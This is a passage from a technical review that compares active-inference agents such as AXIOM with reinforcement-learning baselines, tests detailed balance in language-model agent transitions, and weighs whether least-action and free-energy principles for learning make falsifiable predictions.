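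Suppose an agent can play either of two slot machines. It knows that the first pays out on half of all plays. The second either always pays or never does, and the agent considers both equally likely. The agent's preferences are $\tilde p=0.8$ for a payout and 0.2 for no payout. The preference term is 0.916 for both machines, since each has an even chance of paying. One play of the second machine would reveal which kind it is, an information gain of $\log2\approx0.693$, while playing the first would give no information. Subtracting the information gain from the preference term gives expected free energies of 0.916 and 0.223, so the agent plays the second machine. After that play, neither machine offers any information gain, and the agent chooses between them using only the preference term.

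The strength of the preferences determines how much reward the agent will give up for information. With preferences of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent chooses the unknown machine over any known machine that pays out less than 100% of the time. With preferences of 0.95 and 0.05, it chooses a known machine that pays out more than about 74% of the time. Gershman points out that an agent planning several steps ahead for reward alone would also seek information it could use later. Expected free energy gives information a value even when the agent has no later use for it.

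### Where preferences enter

Both frameworks turn goals into probabilities, but in different parts of the model. Control as inference leaves the model of the world accurate and adds a success variable, whose likelihood contains the reward. Active inference instead biases the prior over observations, so the model predicts that the agent will get what it prefers. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), describes the difference as encoding goals through priors versus through conditioning.

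Where the preferences are placed changes how agents explore. Active inference puts them in the prior, which leads to an information-gain term that sends the agent towards particular things it does not know. For exploration, control as inference has only an entropy bonus, which makes behaviour more random everywhere. When the agent cannot observe the state directly, control as inference also has a term that favours states with unambiguous observations. As a check, Millidge and colleagues built a version of active inference with the preferences in the likelihood. The information-gain term disappeared, and the objective became that of control as inference in a fully observed world.

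Other researchers see a smaller difference. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from optimal control with partial observations. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classifies active inference as a form of control as inference that needs no explicit reward function.

Treating a preference as a probability can seem strange, since likely outcomes are not always desirable. Gershman gives the example of someone born into poverty, who is likely to lack basic goods but does not want to. Friston's school replies that evolution has given organisms prior beliefs in which harmful states are improbable. Gershman observes that if a modeller can set these probabilities to match any utilities, the preference term is ordinary Bayesian decision theory in another notation. Engineers often set them this way, making $\tilde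 p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)}$ for a given reward $r$.

### Learning video games in 10,000 steps

Active inference was long limited to small problems with hand-made models. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) identifies two obstacles to using it on robots: its performance depends heavily on how well the agent's model captures the world, and it requires a great deal of computation.

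*AXIOM* (2025) introduced an agent of the same name, developed at the company VERSES, that learns simple video games from the screen without neural networks or gradient descent. It uses four mixture models, which explain data as coming from clusters. One groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third stores simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The last predicts when an object will switch motions and when a reward will follow, for example after a collision. AXIOM adds a cluster when no existing one explains a new frame well enough, and every 500 frames it tries to merge clusters. It plans by simulating many sequences of actions and choosing the one with the lowest expected free energy.

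Its developers tested it on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they designed with the help of a language model. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. The comparison included two strong reinforcement-learning systems: BBF, which learns without a model of the world, and DreamerV3, which learns such a model with a neural network. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
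|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM has a large lead over DreamerV3 and BBF in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. It scores below both in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as at least on a par with them in every game. It has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3, and updates its model much faster than either rival. But planning adds a quarter to half a second per step, so AXIOM takes longer per step overall than BBF, which does not plan.

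AXIOM's average score was higher in eight of the ten games without the information-seeking term (last column), so that term is not the source of the lead. The developers explain that it draws the agent to states that are informative but carry penalties. Merging clusters mattered much more in some games. Without it, the score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. The results are therefore better evidence for a model made of objects than for planning with expected free energy.

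### Control tasks with and without the information term

Information gain should help most when rewards are rare. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tests this on four classic control problems. The agent has to swing up a pendulum, drive an underpowered car up a hill, raise the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, or swing up and balance a pole on a cart. The reward is constant except near the goal, so at first the agent can't tell from it what to do.

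The agent learns a model of the world with neural networks. Only the last layer of each network has a probability distribution over its weights, which gives the information gain a simple formula. For a hidden state with $d$ dimensions, the gain about how the world changes is

$$\frac d2\log\left(1+\phi^{\mathsf T}S\,\phi\right),$$

where $\phi$ lists the network's features for a state and an action, and the matrix $S$ shrinks in the directions that past data cover. The gain is therefore high in unfamiliar situations and falls as the agent learns. Nuijten and de Vries also ran the agent without its information terms, along with several reinforcement-learning methods. PETS plans with a group of neural networks, and they gave one version of it an exploration bonus tuned separately for each problem. The table shows the fraction of time spent at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over ten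 runs.

| Problem | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Mountain car | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Acrobot | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Cart-pole | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

On three of the problems, the agent without information terms never reached the goal in that episode. When the goal lies beyond the planning horizon, every plan looks equally good to this agent, so it stays near its starting point. The cart-pole is the exception because its pole is so light that random movements often swing it upright, and the agent finds the goal without deliberate exploration. Gameworld's games were also chosen so that they do not depend on difficult exploration, which may explain why AXIOM gained so little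 from the same kind of term.

Two of these comparisons are less favourable to the agent than the averages suggest. On the mountain car task, random actions did nearly as well as the agent. SAC normally needs far more than the 3,000 to 5,000 steps available here, and Nuijten and de Vries included it only as a reference point. They also changed their measure of success after the runs, though the conclusions were mostly the same under the original measure.

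The agent has no separate exploration weight, but Nuijten and de Vries show that the scale of its preferences controls how much it explores. Replacing $r$ with $r/\tau$ in the preferences is equivalent to multiplying the information gains by $\tau$. One scale worked for all four problems, whereas the best bonus for PETS varied from 0 to 10. They expect the right scale to change on larger problems and call their results a proof of concept. When they put walls near the cart, their agent and all the other methods failed because the smooth model could not represent a collision.

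Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, tackled harder tasks but moved further from the theory. They write that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains in state-of-the-art reinforcement learning and had mostly rederived known exploration bonuses. Their own algorithm predicts the full distribution of future rewards from a compressed representation of the state, and does not need a model of how the world changes. Across three groups of simulated-robot tasks, 19 in total, it had the best average rank in every group. Its average ranks for final performance were 1.6 on soft robots, 1.5 on walking and similar movements, and 2.0 on movement from camera images, compared with 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8 for a version without the active-inference component. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not explicitly minimise expected free energy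 and has no separate information term, so its success is weak evidence about that objective.

Active inference agents are no longer the only ones that can learn from few interactions. VERSES presents Gameworld as directly relevant to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that counts the actions an agent needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this general-purpose language model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions. The model benefited from vast earlier training, while AXIOM starts with assumptions about objects hand-written by its developers.

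### Can people read the agent's model?

Proponents also value active-inference agents for their transparency. The variables in *AXIOM* stand for the position, colour and shape of objects, so its developers can draw the future that the agent predicts for a given plan and map where it expects rewards and penalties. In Impact, a game with a ball and a paddle, the map shows an expected penalty at the bottom of the screen, where the player misses the ball. The developers can also track the two terms of the expected free energy, information gain and expected reward, separately. During training on Explode, the information gain fell and the expected reward rose as the agent turned from exploring to exploiting what it had learned.

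This readability helped when a test changed the colours of all the objects halfway through a game. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, which briefly lowered its score. The developers knew which variables held colour and which held shape, so they could tell the agent to identify objects by shape alone, and its performance recovered.

The transparency comes from the hand-built structure, though, not from minimising free energy. Nuijten and de Vries's agent also plans with expected free energy, but its neural networks learn their own description of the world, whose coordinates have no fixed meaning. A person can still inspect the agent's preferences and information gains as separate numbers, but the states they refer to are as hard to interpret as those of other neural networks. AXIOM's developers list its reliance on engineered assumptions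 as its main limitation and hope that future versions will learn these assumptions from data.

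## A least-action measurement on language-model agents

In active inference, a designer chooses the quantity that an agent should minimise and builds it in. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, instead start from the recorded behaviour of agents built on large language models (LLMs). They treat this behaviour as a series of jumps between states and look for a function that the jumps tend to lower. The models' weights stay fixed throughout.

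A state is all the information the agent carries from one step to the next, such as a single word or formula. The agent puts the current state into a prompt, and the model's answer becomes the next state. Since nothing else carries over, the probability $P(f\to g)$ of jumping from state $f$ to state $g$ depends only on $f$, which makes the process a Markov chain.

### Scoring a potential by the jumps that violate it

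Song and colleagues assume that a potential $V$ gives each state a number, with lower numbers for states the agent prefers. They penalise a jump from $f$ to $g$ by $e^{-(V(f)-V(g))/2}$, which is below 1 for a downhill jump and above 1 for an uphill one. The action adds up the penalties, weighted by how likely each jump is:

$$\mathcal A[V]=\sum_{f,g}P(f\to g)\,e^{-(V(f)-V(g))/2}$$

The potential with the lowest action describes the agent best. Because the exponential function is convex, any stationary point of this action is a minimum. Unlike an action in mechanics, this one scores a function on states rather than a path, so a small value does not mean the agent follows a path of least action.

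For a single pair of states, let $p$ be the probability of the forward jump, $q$ that of the backward jump, and $x$ the drop in potential from the first state to the second. The pair contributes $p\,e^{-x/2}+q\,e^{x/2}$, which is lowest at $x=\log(p/q)$, the log ratio of the forward and backward probabilities.

With more than two states, one potential has to suit every pair at once. It can do so exactly if the chain satisfies detailed balance:

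$$\pi(f)\,P(f\to g)=\pi(g)\,P(g\to f)$$

Here $\pi(f)$ is the long-run share of time in state $f$. Every jump is then as frequent as its reverse, so a film of the process would look the same forwards and backwards, as *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) explains. Taking logarithms and setting $V=-\log\pi$ gives

$$\log\frac{P(f\to g)}{P(g\to f)}=V(f)-V(g)$$

Around a closed loop of states, the differences on the right add up to zero, so the log ratios on the left must too. Conversely, if the log ratios add up to zero around every loop, the chain satisfies detailed balance. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) proves this for chains in continuous time. This result, Kolmogorov's criterion, lets researchers test for detailed balance without fitting a potential.

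### A three-state example

Suppose an agent moves between states A, B and C with these probabilities, and otherwise stays where it is:

| Jump | Forward | Backward | Ratio | Drop in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| B to C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| A to C | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |

The drop from A to B plus the drop from B to C is $\ln2+\ln3=\ln6$, the same as the direct drop from A to C. The changes around the loop therefore sum to zero, and a potential of $\ln6$ at A, $\ln3$ at B and 0 at C fits all six probabilities exactly. In the long run the agent spends one ninth of its time in A, two ninths in B and six ninths in C. An agent that starts in A tends to move downhill to C, but once it reaches these long-run proportions, it jumps uphill as often as downhill.

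If we swap the last pair, so that A leads to C with probability 0.05 and C to A with probability 0.3, the agent tends to circulate from A to B to C and back to A. A trip round in that direction is 36 times as likely as the reverse. No potential can describe this, because the agent would have to go downhill all the way round and end up where it started. The action still has a minimum, but the best potential is nearly flat, with B 0.07 and C 0.17 above A.

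A best-fitting potential can be found for circulating agents as well as balanced ones, so finding one is not evidence of detailed balance. The loop test is the empirical test of detailed balance.

### Words that add up to 100

In the first experiment, Song and colleagues gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 and Z as 26, and told it to produce another such word. WIZARDS and BUZZY both qualify. They collected 20,000 generations from each of three models released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

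Claude and Gemini converged on the word ATTITUDE. In a further test from 100 starting strings, including nonsense such as ZZXX, 89 of Claude's runs and 99 of Gemini's reached that word within ten steps. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) saw a similar split when they had models rephrase or translate a sentence repeatedly. Either the output settled into a small set of recurring sentences, or new sentences kept appearing.

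Claude's data cannot test for detailed balance, though, which is a different property from convergence. Claude went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 recorded attempts and from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in 31 of 3,542, which puts the potential of PERSONAL about 4.7 above that of ATTITUDE. The other words with jumps in both directions, PROBLEM and DISCIPLINE, also connect only to ATTITUDE. These links form no closed loops, so a potential would fit them whatever the probabilities were.

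GPT-5 Nano's wider vocabulary did contain loops. Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words with jumps in both directions between every pair, and the forward and backward sums of log probabilities agreed within the sampling error. When they fitted a potential to the same data, its drops had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured log ratios.

The sampling error is large. GPT-5 Nano's generations covered 9,473 different jumps, so the average jump occurred only about twice. If all six jumps in a triplet occurred twice, the standard error of the loop sum would be about 1.7, so a fivefold difference between the forward and backward products would be within one standard error. The test can rule out strong circulation, like that in the altered three-state example, more easily than mild circulation.

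It also leaves out the jumps most likely to break the rule. If the agent almost always follows a loop in one direction, the data would rarely include the reverse jumps, so the loop would not be counted. Of the 9,473 jumps, 8,805 had no recorded reverse. Song and colleagues check these one-way jumps indirectly. If a reverse jump never occurred in $N$ attempts, its probability is probably below about $1/N$, which sets a limit on the potential difference. Most one-way pairs were within the limit, but this can't show that their log ratios cancel around loops. Triangles also don't cover every loop. According to *Conservative deterministic Markov models in mathematical biology* (2026), it is enough to check a basis, a set of loops from which all the others can be built, but the 140 triplets need not form one.

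### An agent that fits formulas

The second agent searches for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Its states are formulas such as $a\tanh(bx)+c$, and several LLMs propose the next one. Song and colleagues showed the models only one earlier formula at a time, so that a single formula could serve as the state. They recorded 50,228 transitions between 7,484 formulas. The forward and backward sums roughly agreed in 620 triplets, and the correlation between potential differences and log ratios was 0.92.

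Fitting a potential produces some correlation even in random data, so the measured correlation needs a baseline. In a later revision, Song and colleagues added two controls. To estimate a floor for the correlation, they kept the number of jumps out of each state but chose the destinations at random. To estimate a ceiling, they simulated a chain that satisfies detailed balance exactly and sampled it as sparsely as the agent's chain. They also tested three more tasks with Qwen2.5-72B, and two "random agents", in which the model's answer served only as the seed for generating the next string of random numbers.

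| Agent | Two-way pairs | Floor | Measured correlation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Random agent, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
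| Random agent, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The formula-fitting result is strong by this standard. The correlation fell only to 0.82 when Song and colleagues kept the 615 pairs with the most data, and the remaining deviations were about as large as sampling error would produce. Results from the other tasks are more mixed. Two of the tasks have only 15 and 7 pairs, and the correlation for the five-letter words, 0.58, is not far above that for the random agents. Song and colleagues call the detailed balance they found a "macroscopic physical law", but in their supplement they more cautiously describe a tendency and treat the correlation as a matter of degree.

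They also looked for a potential that a person could interpret. The fitted potential has a separate value for each formula, which does not show what formulas with low values have in common. They therefore used an automated search to find a function with 49 parameters that computes the potential from features of the formula, such as its complexity. Among the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 0.05, 69.56 per cent lowered this potential, 25.83 per cent raised it and the rest left it unchanged.

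This figure is less impressive than it looks because it should be compared with 50 per cent, not zero. For any potential, either it or its negative decreases in at least half of the transitions that change its value. The search also fitted the potential to the database that the transitions came from, so the percentage measures fit, not prediction. Transitions can also circulate among states even when most of them go downhill.

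Song and colleagues stress that the models tended to move to formulas of low potential even when these did not fit the measurements better. The potential describes what the models tend to write, which can differ from what the task rewards. They suggest using the potential in agent design. If an agent generates several candidates and accepts only one that appears at least $n$ times, the probability of a rare jump is roughly raised to the power $n$, which multiplies the potential by $n$. Raising $n$ would make the agent more directional, and lowering it would let the agent explore.

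### Where a potential could come from

Song and colleagues suggest that LLMs may implicitly learn a potential, something like a sense of how far each state is from the goal, instead of sets of rules and strategies. But detailed balance can have a much simpler cause. Suppose a model ignores the word it is given and picks its answer from a fixed list of favourites, choosing word $g$ with probability $p(g)$. Then

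$$\log\frac{P(f\to g)}{P(g\to f)}=\log p(g)-\log p(f),$$

and $V=-\log p$ satisfies detailed balance exactly, with no goal and no planning. The same holds if the model also favours words similar to the current one, provided the similarity counts equally in both directions. The floor control does not exclude this explanation, because it replaces the favourites with random destinations.

A follow-up by two of the same researchers supports an explanation based on preferred destinations. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, apply the reweighting formula for training with a KL penalty to jumps between states. Let $Q(f\to g)$ be the jump probability before training and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the reward $u(g)$ depends only on where a jump ends, training leads to

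$$P(f\to g)=\frac{Q(f\to g)\,e^{u(g)/\beta}}{Z(f)},$$

with $Z(f)$ as the normalising factor. The log ratio is then

$$\log\frac{P(f\to g)}{P(g\to f)}=\log\frac{Q(f\to g)}{Q(g\to f)}+\frac{u(g)-u(f)}{\beta}+\log Z(g)-\log Z(f)$$

All the terms after the first are differences between the two states, so they cancel around any loop. As training proceeds, the effective $\beta$ falls and these terms outweigh the first one, so the correlation should rise.

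Song and Zhu tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B on two small tasks. In one, the model chose which of eight security tests to run next on an office assistant. In the other, it moved between 12 checkpoints in a heat-conduction problem. The correlation rose during training in both tasks. After they fitted one scale factor per task, the formula predicted the changes in individual jump probabilities fairly well (correlations of 0.76 and 0.89).

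The most informative experiment changed the reward. Adding a large bonus that depended on both the start and the end of a jump lowered the final correlation on the security task from 0.78 to 0.46, even though training still raised the average reward. The emergence of a potential therefore depends on rewards that favour the same destinations from every starting point, and successful training alone is not enough. A second model, Gemma-4-E4B, had a correlation of only 0.10 before training on the task and 0.51 afterwards. The intervals around these values are wide, but the low starting point counts against a law that holds for every model.

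### Other evidence from 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the measurement by December 2026, though several have worked on related questions. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies equilibrium physics to groups of interacting models but leaves direct tests of detailed balance to future work. Those tests are needed to decide whether an equilibrium description is even approximately valid. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) draws potential landscapes for models that repeatedly process their own output, but treats them only as descriptions. A barrier in these landscapes may reflect sparse sampling or the way the researchers reduced text to a few coordinates.

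In *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, Sagawa (2026) measured how far generated text is from being reversible by comparing the probability a model gives a text with the probability it gives the same text in reverse order. When the order of single tokens was reversed, the measure mostly detected broken grammar. When Sagawa reversed the order of whole sentences instead, GPT-2 and the larger Qwen3-4B-Base tended to show more irreversibility for texts that describe causes and effects than for texts without a causal order.

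This does not contradict Song and colleagues, whose states are complete answers. Each jump between states leaves out the tokens the model wrote on the way, and the next prompt contains only the final word or formula. Reducing a process to a few coarse states can hide irreversibility at a finer scale. An agent that keeps its full history never returns to exactly the same state, so it has no closed loops to test unless a researcher first decides which histories count as the same.

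## Whether the principles predict anything or only restate the dynamics

Song and colleagues fitted their potential to jumps they had already recorded, so some agreement was certain. A similar doubt applies to the other accounts, because anyone who already knows how a system moves can almost always write down a quantity that its motion minimises.

### An action for any rule of motion

Let the weights follow any smooth rule $\dot w=f(w)$, and define

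$$A[w]=\frac12\int_0^T|\dot w-f(w)|^2\,dt$$

The integrand is a square, so $A$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the path obeys the rule at every moment. The real path therefore has the least action of all paths from a given start.

The existence of a least-action principle does not rule out any behaviour, since even a learner that always climbs the loss has one. Gradient flow on the loss $\tfrac12w^2$ follows the rule $\dot w=-w$, so a weight that starts at 1 follows $e^{-t}$, which has an action of zero. Over one unit of time, a weight that stays at 1 has an action of 0.5, and one that climbs the loss as $e^t$ has an action of 6.39. For the learner that always climbs the loss, the rule is $\dot w=w$, and the corresponding action is zero for $e^t$ and 0.86 for $e^{-t}$.

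Stationarity is an even weaker condition. For gradient flow, this action equals Pehle and Slotine's up to a term that depends only on the endpoints. Their Lagrangian contains $\nabla L$ only as a square, so reversing the gradient's sign, which turns descent into ascent, leaves the Euler–Lagrange equation unchanged. In the example, that equation is $\ddot w=w$, and both $e^{-t}$ (descent) and $e^t$ (ascent) solve it. Gradient ascent, which steadily increases the loss, therefore also makes this action stationary.

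The free energy principle uses the same squared difference, which Friston and colleagues divide by the strength $\Gamma$ of the random fluctuations. A path that departs from the rule by a velocity $v$ for a time $\tau$ is less likely by a factor of $e^{-v^2\tau/4\Gamma}$. Experiments could contradict that factor, for instance by finding more long jumps than it predicts, but they would test the assumption about noise, not the least-action principle.

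### When a natural Lagrangian exists

For second-order equations $\ddot w^a=F^a(t,w,\dot w)$, the same trick would put the acceleration into the integrand. An ordinary Lagrangian depends only on position, velocity and time, so a given system of equations may not have one. Deciding whether it does is the inverse problem of the calculus of variations, which *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2014) traces to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887.

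*The inverse problem in the calculus of variations* (2020) formulates it as a search for a multiplier, an invertible matrix $g$ for which

$$\sum_b g_{ab}\left(\ddot w^b-F^b\right)=\frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\dot w^a}-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w^a}$$

A suitable multiplier $g$ exists only if a set of algebraic and differential equations, the Helmholtz conditions, has a solution. The exponential factor that adds friction to an optimiser's Lagrangian is one such multiplier, and it works because every weight has the same friction coefficient. If two weights interact through the loss and have different friction coefficients, a common factor fails, and separate factors break a symmetry that the conditions require. A less obvious multiplier may or may not exist.

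A single equation always has a Lagrangian, and in 1941 Jesse Douglas worked out which pairs of equations have one. No complete classification exists for larger systems, according to *Isotropic submanifolds and the inverse problem for mechanical constrained systems* (2014). *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints* (2026) extends the conditions for having a Lagrangian to constrained systems. The claim that a network with millions of weights has a natural Lagrangian therefore restricts its dynamics.

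This restriction is easy to avoid, however. Gitman and Kupriyanov's *On the action principle for a system of differential equations* (2007) shows how to rewrite equations that have no Lagrangian as an equivalent first-order system, which always has an action. It also shows that the motion does not determine the Lagrangian. Motion at constant velocity, $\ddot x=0$, follows from both the usual Lagrangian $\tfrac12\dot x^2$ and $e^{\dot x}$, so a researcher who infers a "kinetic energy" from the motion alone could choose either.

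### Functionals chosen to fit

Chaudhari and Soatto define their potential from the stationary distribution of SGD, so the fall in their free energy is just a fall in the KL divergence between the current distribution and the stationary one. This divergence cannot rise in any Markov process with a stationary distribution, because applying the same random step to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart.

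The weather can lower a free energy in the same sense as SGD, though we wouldn't call that inference. Suppose rain follows a sunny day with probability 0.2, and sun follows a rainy day with probability 0.4. In the long run, two thirds of days are sunny. If today is sunny, the divergence of each day's forecast from the long-run probabilities is 0.405 for today, 0.044 for tomorrow and 0.007 for the day after.

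The substantive claims in Chaudhari and Soatto's work are that the noise has low rank, which they measured, and that $\Phi$ does not depend on the learning rate or batch size. If the second claim is right, halving the temperature squares the relative odds of any two settings of the weights, so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1. A potential defined from the steady state of an arbitrary process need not behave this way. Their experiments examined the noise and the trajectories but did not examine these odds.

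Guo and Schölkopf postulate a Lagrangian and check it at the maximum-likelihood solution, where their field equation becomes

$$-1=\frac1P\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\ell]\right)$$

By a standard identity, the average matrix of second derivatives is $-F$, so the trace is $-P$ and the two sides agree. Any model that satisfies the identity would pass this check, however it learned, and the check depends on the factor $1/P$ that the paper puts into the Lagrangian. The paper does draw one conclusion that could be false, which is that SGD is inefficient because it does not satisfy the Euler–Lagrange equation. It gives no measure of this inefficiency and no test, but a task on which well-tuned SGD learned as fast as Adam would be evidence against the conclusion.

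### Whether the free energy principle is falsifiable

Supporters of the free energy principle agree that it rules nothing out by itself. Friston and colleagues call it almost tautological and no more falsifiable than Hamilton's principle, which gives the path of a particular ball but not instructions for throwing one. They argue that researchers can likewise simulate a particular organism by combining the free energy principle with a generative model.

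Modelling a ball requires a mass and a gravitational field, which other experiments fix, whereas a generative model of an animal requires the modeller to make many choices. *Forced Friends* adds that Hamilton's principle applies to systems that conserve energy, which organisms do not, and concludes that the two principles are at most analogous. It criticises one model of how embryos take shape for averaging over groups of cells until the whole appears to follow a path of least action. Without a theory of which groupings are legitimate, a modeller can always change the grouping until the principle holds.

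Gershman asks which assumptions explain the fit when a free-energy model matches the data. The best-known prediction is predictive coding. Deriving it requires a layered internal model, beliefs that are Gaussian and independent across variables, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and gradient descent. Gershman finds ample experimental support for this combination. But if an experiment contradicted it, a researcher could replace any one of these assumptions and keep the principle. Some predictions are distinctive, such as the prediction that an agent looking for information will also avoid outcomes that vary at random.

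In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) test the mathematics on noisy linear systems with weak links between an agent and its environment, the simplest systems that have the required parts. They find that removing the direct links between inside and outside does not generally create a Markov blanket, because influences that pass through the loop of perception and action still produce correlations. The free energy principle's conditions hold only if agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things.

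They also find that the free energy gradient says little about behaviour even when the conditions hold. Let $P$ be the strength with which the blanket acts on an external state, $R$ the strength of the reverse influence, $b$ the blanket's distance from its average and $\omega$ the random fluctuation. For weak links, the most likely external state given the blanket changes at the first of these rates, while the free energy gradient gives the second:

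$$-\tfrac12(P+R)(b-\omega)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac12(R-P)\,b$$

In the symmetric case, $P=R$, the second rate is zero, so the gradient predicts no movement while the real value keeps changing. The two rates agree only when there is no noise and the agent just observes its environment ($P=0$).

Several defenders replied in 2022. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the calculations and trace part of the problem to misleading notation in earlier papers. They add that the principle leaves open whether systems actually minimise free energy or can merely be described as doing so. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, argues that the principle by design reveals little of interest about linear systems, because on average they settle to a fixed point. Sakthivadivel conjectures that a version based on the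 probabilities of whole paths would do better.

*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (Heins and Da Costa, 2022) derives the conditions under which sparse links produce a Markov blanket in systems with a Gaussian steady state, but leaves open whether realistic models meet those conditions. Ramstead and colleagues cite a conjecture that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large, sparsely connected ones. The critics' reply, *From the free energy principle to a confederation of Bayesian mechanics* (2023), specifies that their target was one of several theories developed under the principle.

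Most of these replies defend the principle by weakening it. If a "thing" must have a Markov blanket by definition, a system without one is not a "thing" and so cannot be a counterexample. The conjecture about large systems is easier to test, because mathematicians can look for a proof or a counterexample and modellers can check particular cases.

Defenders also say that "inference" should not be taken literally. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston calls it a mathematical equivalence with several possible interpretations. He compares it to treating the moon as a sphere, which is exact for describing its orbit but not for landing on it. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) notes that surprise can equal minimised free energy in a system that performs no Bayesian inference. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, an invented critic objects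 that the idea loses its empirical content if everything performs Bayesian inference. By contrast, Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, describes active inference as a falsifiable theory of how brains work and cites recent attempts to distinguish it experimentally from rival theories.

### The value of a restatement

A principle can be useful without making predictions. *A reply to Byrnes on the free energy principle*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defends the principle as a mathematical tool and compares it to Noether's theorem, which physicists use to build models but do not test on its own.

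One benefit of these principles is that they can unify many optimisers, as the Bregman Lagrangians do by placing them in one family, where a single proof gives a convergence rate for every member. Unification is much less useful when nothing follows from belonging to the family. For example, the squared action at the start of this section covers every first-order rule but cannot be used to prove anything about them.

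Researchers can also use a Lagrangian to work out what to calculate. Tanaka and Kunin used Noether's theorem to find how momentum and weight decay change the length of the weight vector, and the resulting formula led to experiments that could have contradicted it. But symmetry is sometimes enough without a Lagrangian, as in Itin's derivation of the Maxwell relation.

New algorithms are the most practical benefit of these principles. Pourcel and colleagues extended a learning method to systems with friction by working from an action. But an algorithm can succeed for reasons unrelated to the principle behind it. For example, AXIOM scored higher in most of its games without the information-seeking part of expected free energy than with it.

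### Testing each account

Three questions separate accounts that predict from those that restate:

1. Did anyone fix the functional before looking at the behaviour it is meant to explain?
2. What possible observation does it forbid?
3. Has anyone checked?

Where an engineer designs a system around a functional, the test concerns whether the system then behaves as the theory requires.

| Account | Fixed in advance? | What it forbids | Has anyone checked? |
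|---|---|---|---|
| Bregman Lagrangians (Wibisono and colleagues) | Partly; Nesterov's equation was already known | Convergence slower than the stated rate on convex losses | Proof, in continuous time |
| Finite-step Lagrangian (Tanaka and Kunin) | Yes, by the optimiser's settings | Effects of weight length at tiny learning rates; divergence in a quadratic valley | Yes; the first prediction holds, the second fails |
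| Doubled particle (Holanda and Cunha) | No | Nothing beyond the training rule | Only the mathematics |
| Squared-gradient action (Pehle and Slotine) | No; the metric is also a choice | Large output changes when one example changes | Proof of a bound; small tests of the learning rule |
| Kinetic energy of beliefs | No; metric and friction are choices | Dependence on the parameters' units | Only the mathematics |
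| Planning objective (Vastola and colleagues) | No | Overshooting in a quadratic valley | Yes; heavy momentum overshoots |
| Learning Lagrangian (Guo and Schölkopf) | No | SGD as efficient as Adam | No |
| Least transport (Karkar and colleagues) | Yes, by design | Any effect of the penalty, if ordinary training already minimises transport | Yes; the penalty has an effect |
| Lagrangian equilibrium propagation (Pourcel and colleagues) | Yes, by design | Gradients that differ from backpropagation's | Yes, in small simulations |
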